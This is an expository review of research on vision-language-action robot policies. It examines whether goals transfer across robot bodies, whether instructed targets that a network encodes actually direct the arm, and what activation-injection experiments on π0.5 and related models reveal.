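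The scoring rewards a particular method as well as the result. An attempt succeeds only if it earns all six points: two for folds made with both arms, one for a final fold made with the right arm, and three for how good the folded shirt looks. A robot that made the last fold perfectly with its left arm would fail. A test of motor equivalence should accept different methods, because a goal stays the same when the method changes. The shirt also always started flat on the table, and the protocol didn't include moving it halfway through. The experiment therefore shows that a folding routine can carry over with a different grasp, but it only weakly tests whether π0.7 pursues the goal of a folded shirt by finding another way when something interferes.

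All these robots received joint angles as commands. For the earlier models, switching to gripper positions brought no clear gain in transfer. This doesn't support the guess, based on simple linear networks, that using gripper positions should make policies represent the goal and the body more separately. But success rates are a poor measure of how a policy represents them.

### A new grasp without a new goal

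The vertical grasp looks like evidence that π0.7 represents the result it wants and works out how a UR5e can achieve it. But a much simpler calculation would produce the same grasp. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the light arms tilt their grippers by 40° for both cups and shirts, and that the UR5e picks up cups with no tilt. A network could then fill in the missing case:

tilt(shirt, UR5e) ≈ tilt(shirt, light) + tilt(cup, UR5e) − tilt(cup, light) = 40° + 0° − 40° = 0°.

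The rule is to do what the light arm does, corrected for the way the UR5e usually grasps things. It keeps task and body separate and combines them correctly, but only as two parts of a movement, and it doesn't represent the folded shirt at all. π0.7 must be doing something more complicated, but we can't tell from its success rate whether that is a more complicated version of the same rule.

Transfer is evidence that the network doesn't use an unrelated pattern for every pairing of task and robot. If it did, it would have nothing to use when a UR5e had to handle a shirt, a pairing it never practised. Different pairings must therefore share something, but the sharing could be anywhere from the image encoder to the last layers of the action expert.

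Skills could transfer even with an entangled code. In the earlier example with the code g·b, the network represents goals with the opposite sign on the heavy arm, and the action expert flips the sign back. If both steps apply to every task, the network can learn them from other tasks on the heavy arm and then use them for a new one. The new skill would work, even though a goal probe trained on the light arm would be wrong every time on the heavy arm.

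Ai and colleagues also caution that their data are so varied that they can't always tell which skills are new, and that the model may be "remixing" things it has done elsewhere. They argue that such remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that someone who wants a shirt folded needn't care whether the skill is new or remixed. That's a fair answer for a company selling robots, but someone who wants to know whether an edit to the network's goals would also carry over needs to know what the model is remixing.

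### Pictures of the next few seconds

The 80% figure comes from a version of π0.7 that works with a second network, which Ai and colleagues call a world model. The world model has 14 billion parameters and began as an image generator called BAGEL. It takes the current camera images and a short description of the next step, and generates images of what the front camera and both wrist cameras should show once the step is complete. π0.7 receives these subgoal images along with its usual inputs. The world model replaces them every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

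These pictures specify more than the state of the shirt. They start from the robot's current views, so they can show the UR5e's own grippers, and the wrist views can show where each gripper should be relative to the cloth. According to Ai and colleagues, the pictures show grasps predicted to be reasonable for the new robot, and π0.7 uses them as a hint. So π0.7 gets its goal from outside, in a form already fitted to the robot's body.

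With these pictures, the policy only has to find the movement that leads from the current view to the next one, a much easier problem that engineers call inverse dynamics. π0.7 learned so much faster with subgoal images that Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of its training examples. The UR5e's other tasks could teach the policy most of what it needs for this, since they show how the arms must move to change what the cameras see. Knowledge of what a half-folded shirt should look like could stay in the world model.

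π0.7 also folded towels and shirts on the UR5e without the pictures, though less well. This is better evidence for an internal goal than the headline result, because words don't specify where the gripper should be. It still isn't decisive, because a separate language model can break the task into steps for π0.7. Ai and colleagues also don't report how often the vertical grasp occurred with and without pictures, so either network could have been responsible for it. The pictures can also determine the outcome. They were critical when π0.7 had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of what it had practised.

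If the pictures account for most of the transfer, the world model is a sensible place to look for a body-independent goal. To draw a UR5e folding a shirt, the world model has to combine laundry handled by one robot with the appearance of another. Ai and colleagues call such combinations "visual analogies", but they did not examine how the network represents the robot or the laundry. A useful experiment would be to give π0.7 one photograph of the finished shirt, with no robot in it and no wrist views. The policy might need some extra training to use such a picture, but it would then have to work out the grasp from the goal alone.

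### Movements described in words

π0.7 had at least controlled a UR5e before. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, tried robots that were missing from the training data altogether, and gave their policy no further training on them.

In Language-Action Pre-training (LAP), a program converts each chunk of recorded actions into a sentence describing the gripper's net movement, such as "move forward 5 cm". The backbone learns to predict these sentences from the camera images, the instruction and the gripper's current position. As in π0.7, a separate action expert produces the precise movement, and its errors don't alter the backbone. The sentences are used only in training, to shape the backbone. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces output. Zha and colleagues argue that a model pretrained on ordinary language loses less of what it knows if its new task is also in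 ordinary language.

They tested the resulting three-billion-parameter policy on a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM arm and a seven-joint Kinova arm. Each robot had two tasks, such as sorting objects into a basket or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was over 50%. Five published VLAs never succeeded on any of the new robots.

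An unfamiliar body can't fully explain those zeros, because four of the five policies also did very badly on a standard Franka set-up that Zha and colleagues' own policy had trained on. One of the four, X-VLA, was designed to adapt to a new robot by learning a new soft prompt, which this test didn't allow. The most informative failure is that of a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the standard set-up, which did as well as LAP there but scored zero on the other three robots.

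Zha and colleagues also trained comparison policies with the same architecture and data, changing only what the backbone learned to predict. On the new robots, the best of these succeeded about half as often as LAP. They all output gripper movements, so a common command format allowed some transfer but was not enough to match LAP. The policies differed much less in how accurately they predicted movements recorded on unseen robots. LAP's average error was 0.151, about 10% lower than the 0.168 of the version trained on conventional action codes. An error of a centimetre can make a grasp fail, so a large gain in success needn't reflect an equally large change in the network's representations.

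LAP mainly shares a path between robots. "Move left 5 cm" could be part of taking a cup to the sink or a knife to a drawer. Different limbs also share a trajectory in Raibert's model of handwriting. LAP's network receives the gripper's position and orientation and whether it is open, but not the joint angles, so it has to handle differences in appearance, cameras and grippers more than differences in joints. Every robot in the test had a single arm.

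### Shared paths and shared objects

In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of shared description, which gives some idea of what helps most. They trained policies to predict three things besides actions: boxes around the objects to be handled, phrases such as "move left and down", and a trace of the gripper's future path across the camera image. They call a description behaviour-aligned if it helps to predict the right action and looks similar for different robots doing the same task. The boxes show which objects are involved, which is part of the goal, while the phrases and traces describe the path.

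The policies first learned from three simulated robots in varied kitchens, then from 50 demonstrations of each task on each new robot. All three descriptions improved transfer overall, traces the most and boxes the least. This again suggests that a shared path carries over most easily. But the comparison isn't quite a fair test of goals, because the instruction already names the object, and a box doesn't show where the object should end up.

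Two of the new robots used a gripper that had appeared in the earlier training. With the largest dataset and all three descriptions, policies for these robots often matched or beat those trained on a large dataset from the same robot. A third robot had an unfamiliar gripper, and its policies remained well behind. For this robot, traces alone worked better than all three descriptions. Sridhar and colleagues also removed the actions from the earlier training, leaving only boxes and traces. This still gave a 14% improvement overall over no earlier training, but it did not help the robot with the unfamiliar gripper.

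Asking the policy to output a description before acting made little difference, so, as with LAP, the benefit must have come mostly from how training changed the activations. The benefit also appeared on two real arms, where adding the descriptions to training raised task progress by 28%. Without descriptions, the simulated data had improved on the real arms' own demonstrations by only 7%. All the simulated robots shared the same distribution of camera positions, kitchens and tasks, so the descriptions matched across bodies better than they usually would.

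### People as another body

A human hand is a harder test, because it differs from a gripper far more than one gripper differs from another. Developers still add videos of people to their robot data, and XPENG Robotics' *Inside Fe0* describes this practice as known to work but rarely understood. Models don't automatically match the two kinds of video. In *SALA* (2026), a latent-action code trained only to reconstruct video matched real human clips to robot clips of the same task 3.8% of the time. Aligning the code by meaning raised this to 34.2%.

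In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on human and robot data, with no special method of alignment. People with cameras on their heads and wrists repeated four household tasks for a total of 14 hours. Software tracked their hands and converted the position of the palm and two fingers into the kind of command that moves a gripper. These commands left out opening and closing, which is hard to measure on a hand, so the model had to learn that from robot data. The training mix had equal shares of human data and robot data from the most similar task. In each case, only people had demonstrated what the test required.

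| Task | What only people had demonstrated | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Doing it in the test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Doing it in the test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Handling new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg-sorting experiment is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a change of goal can pass between bodies, because the human data changed the outcome the robot was supposed to bring about. Robots had practised putting eggs into cartons but not sorting them. People demonstrated putting white eggs in the left carton and brown ones in the right, and the robot then followed this rule with its gripper. No separate language model was choosing the steps, so the policy itself must have learned the rule.

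Even so, the policy may have learned a rule about movement, such as going left after picking up something white, because the cartons' positions define the sorting rule. Left is the same direction for a hand and a gripper, so a movement rule could carry over between them. A better test would put white eggs in a carton with a blue label and move that carton between attempts. If the robot still sorted the eggs correctly, it would be following a rule about where they should end up.

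In the spice and dresser tasks, a high-level part of the system chose each step in words and a low-level part carried it out. Kareer and colleagues tried training only one part at a time on the human data, and neither version worked as well as training both. When only the high-level part was trained on human data, it could give the correct instruction to put the necklace in the jewellery box, but the low-level part sometimes put it in the organiser, so a correct instruction was not enough to ensure the right action. When only the low-level part was trained on human data, the high-level part kept selecting a spice bottle that the robot had already picked up.

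How much the robot gained from the human data depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training had been. With no earlier robot training, or with a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, the human data didn't help. With three quarters or more of that variety, the human data helped a lot, and adding data from other kinds of robot increased the benefit further. On the egg task, more varied robot training did little by itself, but it greatly increased what the policy could learn from the human data.

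The researchers also collected 400 demonstrations of table clearing on a UR5 and tested the policy on a different arm. Like the human data, the UR5 data improved the result but was not as good as data from the arm itself.

### What overlapping activations can hide

Kareer and colleagues think varied training helps because it produces representations that don't depend on the body. To support this, they averaged the first 200 vectors of the backbone's output for each observation and plotted the averages with t-SNE, which places vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. Without earlier robot training, observations of people and robots formed separate clouds. The clouds overlapped more as training became more varied. Zha and colleagues found a similar overlap between familiar and unfamiliar robots in LAP.

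Overlap between the arms' clouds is weaker evidence than it seems, as the two codes from the worked example show. Both arms use the same two values under the entangled code g·b, so their clouds coincide exactly if both objects are equally common, even though a goal probe doesn't transfer. The probe does transfer under the factorised code (g, b), but the clouds would be separate on a map because the second number differs between the arms.

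Overlap between whole clouds of activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared code for goals. Stronger evidence would be activations for a person sorting eggs landing near those for a robot sorting eggs and far from those for a robot clearing the table. A cross-body probe would be better still, because it doesn't depend on how t-SNE flattens the activations. LAP's overlap also has a simpler explanation. Zha and colleagues averaged activations from just before the model outputs its action words, and it had been trained to output the same words for the same gripper movement on any robot.

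More varied training increased the overlap and improved transfer, but it also changed many other things in the network. The two appearing together is therefore also weak evidence that the overlap causes the transfer. Showing that it does would require changing the overlap while keeping the training data the same.

### Separate weights for separate bodies

Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* that forcing human and robot representations together can do harm. Let o_h and o_r be a person's and a robot's view of the same object in the same position. An ideal encoder f would remove the difference between the bodies, so that f(o_h) = f(o_r) = z. A deterministic decoder that receives only z must then produce the same action for the person and the robot. In everyday videos people don't move as robots do, so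 this action will be wrong for at least one of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the network needs some weights specific to each body.

The argument is sound for a decoder that receives only z, but it doesn't rule out a goal that is independent of the body. If the decoder also receives the body's identity, b, it can produce different actions for a human and a robot from the same z, so z and b form a factorised code. Giving each body its own decoder is another way to supply b.

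Li and colleagues tested their design with robot demonstrations of six tasks and about 28 hours of accurate right-hand movements recovered from 532 cooking videos. The bodies share most of the network's layers, but each has its own small networks for taking in actions and body positions and for producing actions. With robot data from only three settings per task, the design succeeded in 41.5% of attempts with new objects and backgrounds. A version in which both bodies shared the action networks succeeded in 17.5%, and a policy trained only on robot data succeeded in 12.0%.

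They also tried EgoBridge, which trains the network to represent humans and robots similarly when their actions are similar, but it reached only 16.6%. EgoBridge requires the network to compress each image into a single vector, and the same compression without EgoBridge gave 14.7%. So the compression probably accounts for most of the shortfall, and the experiment gives little reason to think that alignment itself hurts performance.

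The robot seems to have learned about movement from these videos, as well as how to recognise objects. Li and colleagues looked at six tasks in settings where the human data had clearly helped. On five of them, whenever the policy trained only on robot data failed, it got close to the object but missed by a few centimetres. It succeeded 29.2% of the time, against 82.8% for the policy that had also learned from people. On the sixth task, pouring, the robot-only policy often failed even to approach the object, so Li and colleagues could not tell which kind of knowledge had helped.

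These results seem to conflict with those of Kareer and colleagues, who treated human hands as another robot, but the two teams started from different networks. Kareer and colleagues began with π0.5, which had already been trained on data from many robots. Without that training, they found no benefit from human data. Li and colleagues began with a pretrained image encoder and trained everything else from scratch. The human data also differed. Li and colleagues used videos of people cooking naturally, whereas Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat the test tasks in short episodes, much as a robot operator would. Separate weights may matter most when the network has had little training on different bodies or when those bodies move very differently. Training π0.5 on the cooking videos with and without separate weights could test this.

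## An instructed target that is encoded but does not direct the arm

A robot can receive the right instruction and still do something else. Kareer and colleagues' policy, for example, put a necklace in the organiser when the instruction named the jewellery box. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Shaohan Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced such failures. They kept the scene the same, changed only which object the instruction named, and recorded which object the robot went for. They also examined the activations of some of the same policies, so their study compares what a robot was told to do, what its network encodes and what it does.

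### Asking for another object in the same scene

Most of the tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm does household tasks. Its LIBERO-Object part has ten scenes with six objects each, and the training data pair every scene with a single instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues replaced "ketchup" with the name of each other object in the scene, such as "milk". All the objects were within reach and had appeared in training. The basket and the kind of movement stayed the same, so a robot that could do the original task only had to choose a different object.

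They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the camera images will change. LingBot-VA predicts future images as it acts, while FastWAM learns from video but skips the prediction when it runs. All four had been fine-tuned on the whole LIBERO benchmark. The two VLAs also controlled a real robot in six scenes, each with the same six objects arranged differently.

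| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
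| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Every model went for the requested object less often than the roughly 17% expected from picking one of the six objects at random. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because on the few occasions when π0.5 went for the requested object in simulation, it put the object in the basket 88% of the time. Learning to predict images didn't help, since both world-action models followed the new instruction less often than π0.5 did.

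It's less clear what the robots were pursuing instead. Jiang and colleagues changed the words but didn't move the objects, so their results don't show whether the robots were pursuing the ketchup itself or whatever stood in its usual place.

### Policies that can follow instructions but have not needed to

The same policies respond to language in other ways. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence like "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully" and measured success at the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 64.9% and GR00T N1.7 from 98.5% to 52.8%. Replacing only the object names with random nouns lowered success much less, to 96.6% and 94.4%.

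LIBERO-Goal, another part of the benchmark, has ten tasks that share the same objects and layout, so a model can't infer the task from the starting scene. All four models succeeded at least 97% of the time with the right instruction, but only 4.0% to 12.0% of the time with a random sentence, roughly what they would achieve by guessing among the ten tasks. So a model that ignores the word "milk" in one scene depends almost completely on the instruction in another.

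The training data can account for this difference. Suppose each scene s always comes with the same instruction, c(s). A policy π(a | s, c) that reads the instruction then makes exactly the same predictions in training as a policy that looks only at the scene:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s, c(s)).

Training can't favour either policy, because both make the same errors on every training example. They behave differently only when someone asks for the milk in the ketchup scene. In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, one scene comes with ten instructions, so π′ would have to spread its predictions over ten tasks and would do badly in training.

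This makes the failure less surprising and less general than it appears from the figures. Jiang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on data with one task per scene produces policies that choose what to do based on the scene rather than the instruction, even if a high success rate makes them appear to follow instructions. They did not show that VLAs are unable to connect a word with an object.

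A conflicting instruction still has some effect on these policies. When π0.5 was asked for a different object, such as the milk instead of the ketchup, but went for the original one anyway, it completed the task about 80% of the time, compared with its usual 98%.

To see where the words take effect, Jiang and colleagues read out the movements that each model was predicting at its intermediate layers. They took one successful run per model and repeated the computation at every point where the robot had planned its next movements. The images, joint positions and random noise stayed the same, and only the instruction changed. At each layer they applied the model's own final output step early, which turns half-finished activations into a rough prediction â of the movement. They then measured the distance from the prediction under the original instruction:

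D = (1/d) · |â_new − â_original|²,

where d is the number of values in the prediction. In all four models, a random sentence generally changed the predictions most, another visible object less, and an absent object least.

So the words do reach the part of the network that produces movement. But D measures only how far a prediction moves, not whether it moves towards the milk. A better measure would be how far the prediction moves along the direction from a normal reach for the ketchup to a normal reach for the milk. The changes in the predictions also grew as the models refined their action chunks, but this is partly to be expected, because each refinement starts from the result of the previous one.

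### What the probes can and cannot read

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model once for every pairing of scene and object, 60 in simulation and 36 on the real robot, and averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. The probes were almost perfect on pairings left out of their training, before and after the models were fine-tuned. A second set of probes identified the scene almost as well.

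When the policy is told to fetch the milk but fetches the ketchup, probes that still decode "milk" may be detecting only the trace that any word in the prompt leaves, not a goal. Their input comes from the words of the instruction, which include "milk", so a probe on the word vectors before they entered the network could probably do just as well. The probes' accuracy before fine-tuning also suggests that they read something a pretrained language model already supplies.

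A harder test would be to probe for the requested object in the action expert, which has no word vectors of its own. If the probe still worked there, the network would have done more with the word than store it.

The scene probes are more informative, because the word vectors contain nothing about the camera images when they enter the network. If a probe can decode the scene from them later, the network must have mixed information from the images into them. On the real robot, every scene came with the same six requests, so the scene could not be inferred from the words alone.

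Fine-tuning also changed which information dominated these activations. Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's activations with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, requests for the same object grouped together regardless of scene. Afterwards, requests still grouped by object in the first layer, but in the middle layers they grouped by scene. The last layer was more scattered, though some grouping by object remained.

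They then put numbers on this shift. They broke the activations into twelve components, using the same components before and after fine-tuning, and asked how well the scene and the object predict each one. If R²_S is the share of a component's variance that the scene predicts, R²_T the share that the target object predicts, and R²_ST the share they predict together, then

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T and U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

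are the parts that only the scene or only the object can account for. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target in all twelve components of every layer they analysed.

Probes can still be near-perfect as the object accounts for less and less of the activity, because a probe can pick out a weak signal as long as it is consistent. This is a plausible description of how a policy comes to choose its target based on the scene, but not yet an explanation. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning changed the activations and the behaviour together, and they did not alter one to see what happened to the other.

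Their calculation also adds the effects of scene and object without allowing them to interact. If the network encoded "milk" differently in each scene, the scene-specific part of the code would count as unexplained variance. Object and scene would then be entangled in the same way as goal and body in the code g·b. The probes' success on new pairings shows that at least part of the object's code is common to several scenes, though that part may come from the word alone.

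### Measuring the influence of the instruction

Jiang and colleagues suggest that readable information might also fail to direct the arm because the action expert takes little from the instruction. For each vector in the action chunk, they summed what it received through attention from each input vector across all layers, then compared the lengths of the sums. In π0.5, the instruction supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. In GR00T N1.7, the corresponding figures were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%. Images or the robot's own joint readings supplied more.

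These shares are a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. On RoboTwin's standard scenes, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%, a loss of about a third, even though the share was only 1.7%. On LIBERO the share was always about a quarter, but the loss ranged from 15% of the original success rate on long tasks to 88% on LIBERO-Goal. Words can also act indirectly by changing the vectors that represent the images, and that effect would be counted in the images' share. Choosing one object out of six also takes little information.

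In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. This fits the idea that the network fails to connect the new word with the new object. The evidence would be stronger if shifting the attention to the BBQ sauce also redirected the gripper there.

Two other studies did intervene in the network. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention to images or to text and measured how the robot's performance changed. It found that π0.5 relies mainly on a concentrated route from images to actions, with a limited role for language. OpenVLA, an older open-source model that generates actions one token at a time, as a language model generates words, draws on both images and text, so reliance on the scene varies between models. The policies tested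 attended to the parts of the image that matter for the task but often did not respond to small changes of meaning in the instruction. Robot training also reorganised π0.5's representations of text much more than its representations of images, which agrees with the shift that Jiang and colleagues saw.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used a finer intervention on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and corrupted the instruction in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text. Then they put the activations from the intact instruction back into one layer of the action expert and measured how much this changed the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. A large change means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

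Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it had about as little as using a synonym. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a much larger effect. A direction in these instructions can identify the object, as in "the left plate", so the policies may have been choosing a different plate. They may also have linked "right" with moving right. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they can show that the word influenced the movement but not that the robot understood it.

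Most of the layer-by-layer results come from a faster method that estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. In several of π0.5's layers, the estimate for reversed directions was close to zero when the real effect was large. Claims about exactly where π0.5 uses language therefore need to be tested with the slower method of making the actual replacements.

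In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions changed the action a great deal but barely changed the overall pattern of similarities between activations. A small change in a network's representations can therefore affect the arm a lot, and Jiang and colleagues found that an easily readable change may affect it very little. Based on prompt tests and activation injection, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports that the prompt is readable in π0.5 but only weakly affects its behaviour.

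### A newer model that breaks its habits

The best evidence that instructions can overcome a robot's habit is π0.7's performance at reverse bussing, Ai and colleagues' test with the bin and the tub swapped. The robot sorts seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of rubbish, earning one point for each object it puts where the instruction asks. A robot that sticks to its habit scores zero out of 12, so π0.7 can't have beaten its predecessors by doing the habitual task better.

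The other test, reverse fridge to microwave, is weaker evidence. Four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the familiar task of moving food from fridge to microwave also requires. A robot could therefore score 67% without moving the plate. This was also the task in which π0.7 depended on generated pictures.

Ai and colleagues also tried instructions that describe an object without naming it, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 again did significantly better than its predecessors, and it did better still when given generated pictures. To find the spoon from this description, a policy must do more than carry a trace of the word "spoon" through the network, so these results are better evidence of an encoded goal than the probes are. But the policy didn't have to override a strong habit to follow these instructions.

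These results show that a VLA doesn't have to choose what to do by the scene, but they don't show what made the difference. π0.7 differs from π0.5 in size, data and its much more detailed prompts, and it was tested without task-specific fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow benchmark can't be the whole cause, since the earlier models also repeated habitual actions in Physical Intelligence's own tests, but it may make the problem worse. Giving π0.7 Jiang and colleagues' requests for other objects, before and after fine-tuning it on LIBERO, could show whether fine-tuning does this. If the argument about training data is right, adding demonstrations of several tasks in each scene should prevent most of the harm.

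### Why a shared readout would not be enough

All the simulated requests for a different object went to one kind of arm, so they don't show whether its code for the target would carry over to another body. Even if a probe for the requested object, trained on one arm, passed the test of cross-body readout by working perfectly on every other arm, the result might mean little. When the instruction conflicted with the scene, a perfect readout of the request would have correctly predicted where π0.5 was heading in only 13.0% of simulated trials, and GR00T N1.7 in 1.3%. A safety monitor built on this probe would report the requested object, such as the milk, even while the gripper was closing on the ketchup.

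When a policy controls several robots, its habits can depend on the body as well as the scene. If one arm mostly fetched ketchup in training and another mostly fetched butter, seeing the arm helps the policy predict the task. If h(s, b) is the object that body b usually fetches in scene s, a policy that follows its habits will pursue h(s, b) whatever goal g the user requests. It could then encode "milk" identically for both arms but fetch ketchup with one and butter with the other, so the goal it pursues would depend on the body even though the goal it encodes would not.

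Two arms might also do the same thing without following the request. If the habit depends only on the scene, both will fetch the ketchup, and this will look like a shared goal. A test across bodies should therefore use instructions that conflict with what each robot usually does in that scene.

It would also help to train probes to predict the object the robot went for instead of the object in the instruction. In a scene where the robot always takes the ketchup, such a probe could succeed just by recognising the scene, so researchers would need scenes in which the same policy follows the instruction only some of the time. π0.5 may provide some, since it went for the requested object in about one trial in eight. If a probe could tell those trials from the others before the arm moved, and could still do so on a different arm, it would be reading something much closer to the goal the policy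 pursues.

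## Replaying one task's internal activity in another scene

Researchers have to change a policy's activations to find out what they do. Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang did this on a large scale in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then used them to overwrite its activations during another. The most affected robots abandoned the second task and moved as they had in the first.

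Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs contain motor programs tied to absolute positions in the workspace. They argue that in models with a separate action expert, the backbone selects the goal and the expert produces the movement. If that's right, researchers should look for a body-independent goal in the backbone. But the paper's most striking result comes from overwriting layers very close to the output, so it reveals little about how the policy represents goals.

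### Recording task A and overwriting task B

Suppose task A is to put a bowl on a plate and task B is to turn on a stove. The robot first performs A successfully, and the researchers save the activations h_A(ℓ, t) of each layer ℓ at each time step t. The robot then starts on B, with B's scene in front of its cameras. At every step the researchers replace the live activations of certain layers with the saved ones:

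h_B(ℓ, t) ← h_A(ℓ, t).

In π0.5 these are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The replacement covers only the 50 vectors that will become the action chunk, so the backbone processes B's images and instruction as usual. If B lasts longer than the recording, the policy runs without replacement for the remaining steps.

To measure whose movement results, let a be the robot's command at some moment under injection, a_A its command at that moment in the recorded run of A, and a_B its command in an ordinary run of B. The difference

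Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

is positive when the command points more in A's direction than in B's. Grant and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties and leave them out, so that

override rate = Pr(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05).

This measure only shows which of two tasks the movement resembles more. A command with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.1 to B counts as an override, although it isn't much like either.

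### Results for five models

Besides π0.5 and X-VLA, the tests covered OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements; GR00T N1.5, a predecessor of N1.7; and SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters. The figures in this table come from LIBERO.

| Model | Episodes | Completed task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
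| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

π0.5 produced almost no ties, so its rate hardly depends on how one treats them. X-VLA's does, because an earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* puts its share of ties at 60%. The choice of measure matters too. When Grant and colleagues compared the direction in which the gripper was travelling instead of the whole command, and counted ties, X-VLA scored 52.8% and GR00T N1.5 only 6.7%.

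The two lowest rates in the table are averages of very different results. GR00T N1.5 scored 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal, 52.2% on LIBERO-Object and 33.3% on longer tasks. SmolVLA scored 78.6% when the researchers overwrote its action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote its backbone. The intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker, because it replaced only what part of each layer adds to the activations and let the model compute the rest as usual.

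When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, the arm's movements had almost no relation to either task, yet they were closer to A's in 50% of episodes, and in 45.5% in a larger repeat. Scrambling a policy therefore gives an override rate of about 50%, so such a rate doesn't mean that the recording took control in half the episodes. With the actual recording, π0.5's rate was 99.6%, so the recording's content must matter.

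It's less clear how much the recording's content matters. In one set of tests, the override rate was 100% with the recording in its original order and 87.0% with its time steps shuffled. A shuffled recording can't reproduce a reach, a grasp and a release in sequence, so a high override rate may partly reflect a general tendency to move towards one side of the table. Comparing the gripper's whole path is a stricter test. By this measure, π0.5 was closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 45.8% on long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the last figure to runs that injection cut short.

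Failing at task B isn't evidence of override either, because giving π0.5 the wrong instruction, with no injection, cut its success on LIBERO-Goal from 91.5% to 0.0%. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by keeping B's instruction throughout and mixing the two sets of activations as (1 − m)·h_B + m·h_A. The robot moved more like A in none of 35 episodes at m = 0, 4 at m = 0.25, 34 at m = 0.5 and all 35 from m = 0.75 upwards. The recording therefore biases the movement gradually.

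LIBERO-Goal also supplied most of π0.5's episodes, and its ten tasks share the same objects in the same places. Because the bowl is where it was during the recording, a robot that reaches it could be heading for either the bowl or that location. Finding out which one the injected activity represents requires moving the bowl between the recording and the replay.

### A gripper closing on empty air

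Grant and colleagues did this on a real UR10e, a larger relative of the UR5e. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven table-top tasks. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 76.2% of ordinary attempts. They then swapped the recorded internal activity between two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| What the researchers injected | Stacked the blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack the blocks |
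|---|---|---|
| Recording of the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight attempts that failed to move the toy, the arm still reached for it first and went off course only after losing its grip.

Next the researchers moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours the wrong way round. Moving an object by about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

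### Why the arm could hardly have done anything else

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that π0.5 represents places rather than objects, because the intervention would produce the same result in a policy with a perfectly abstract goal.

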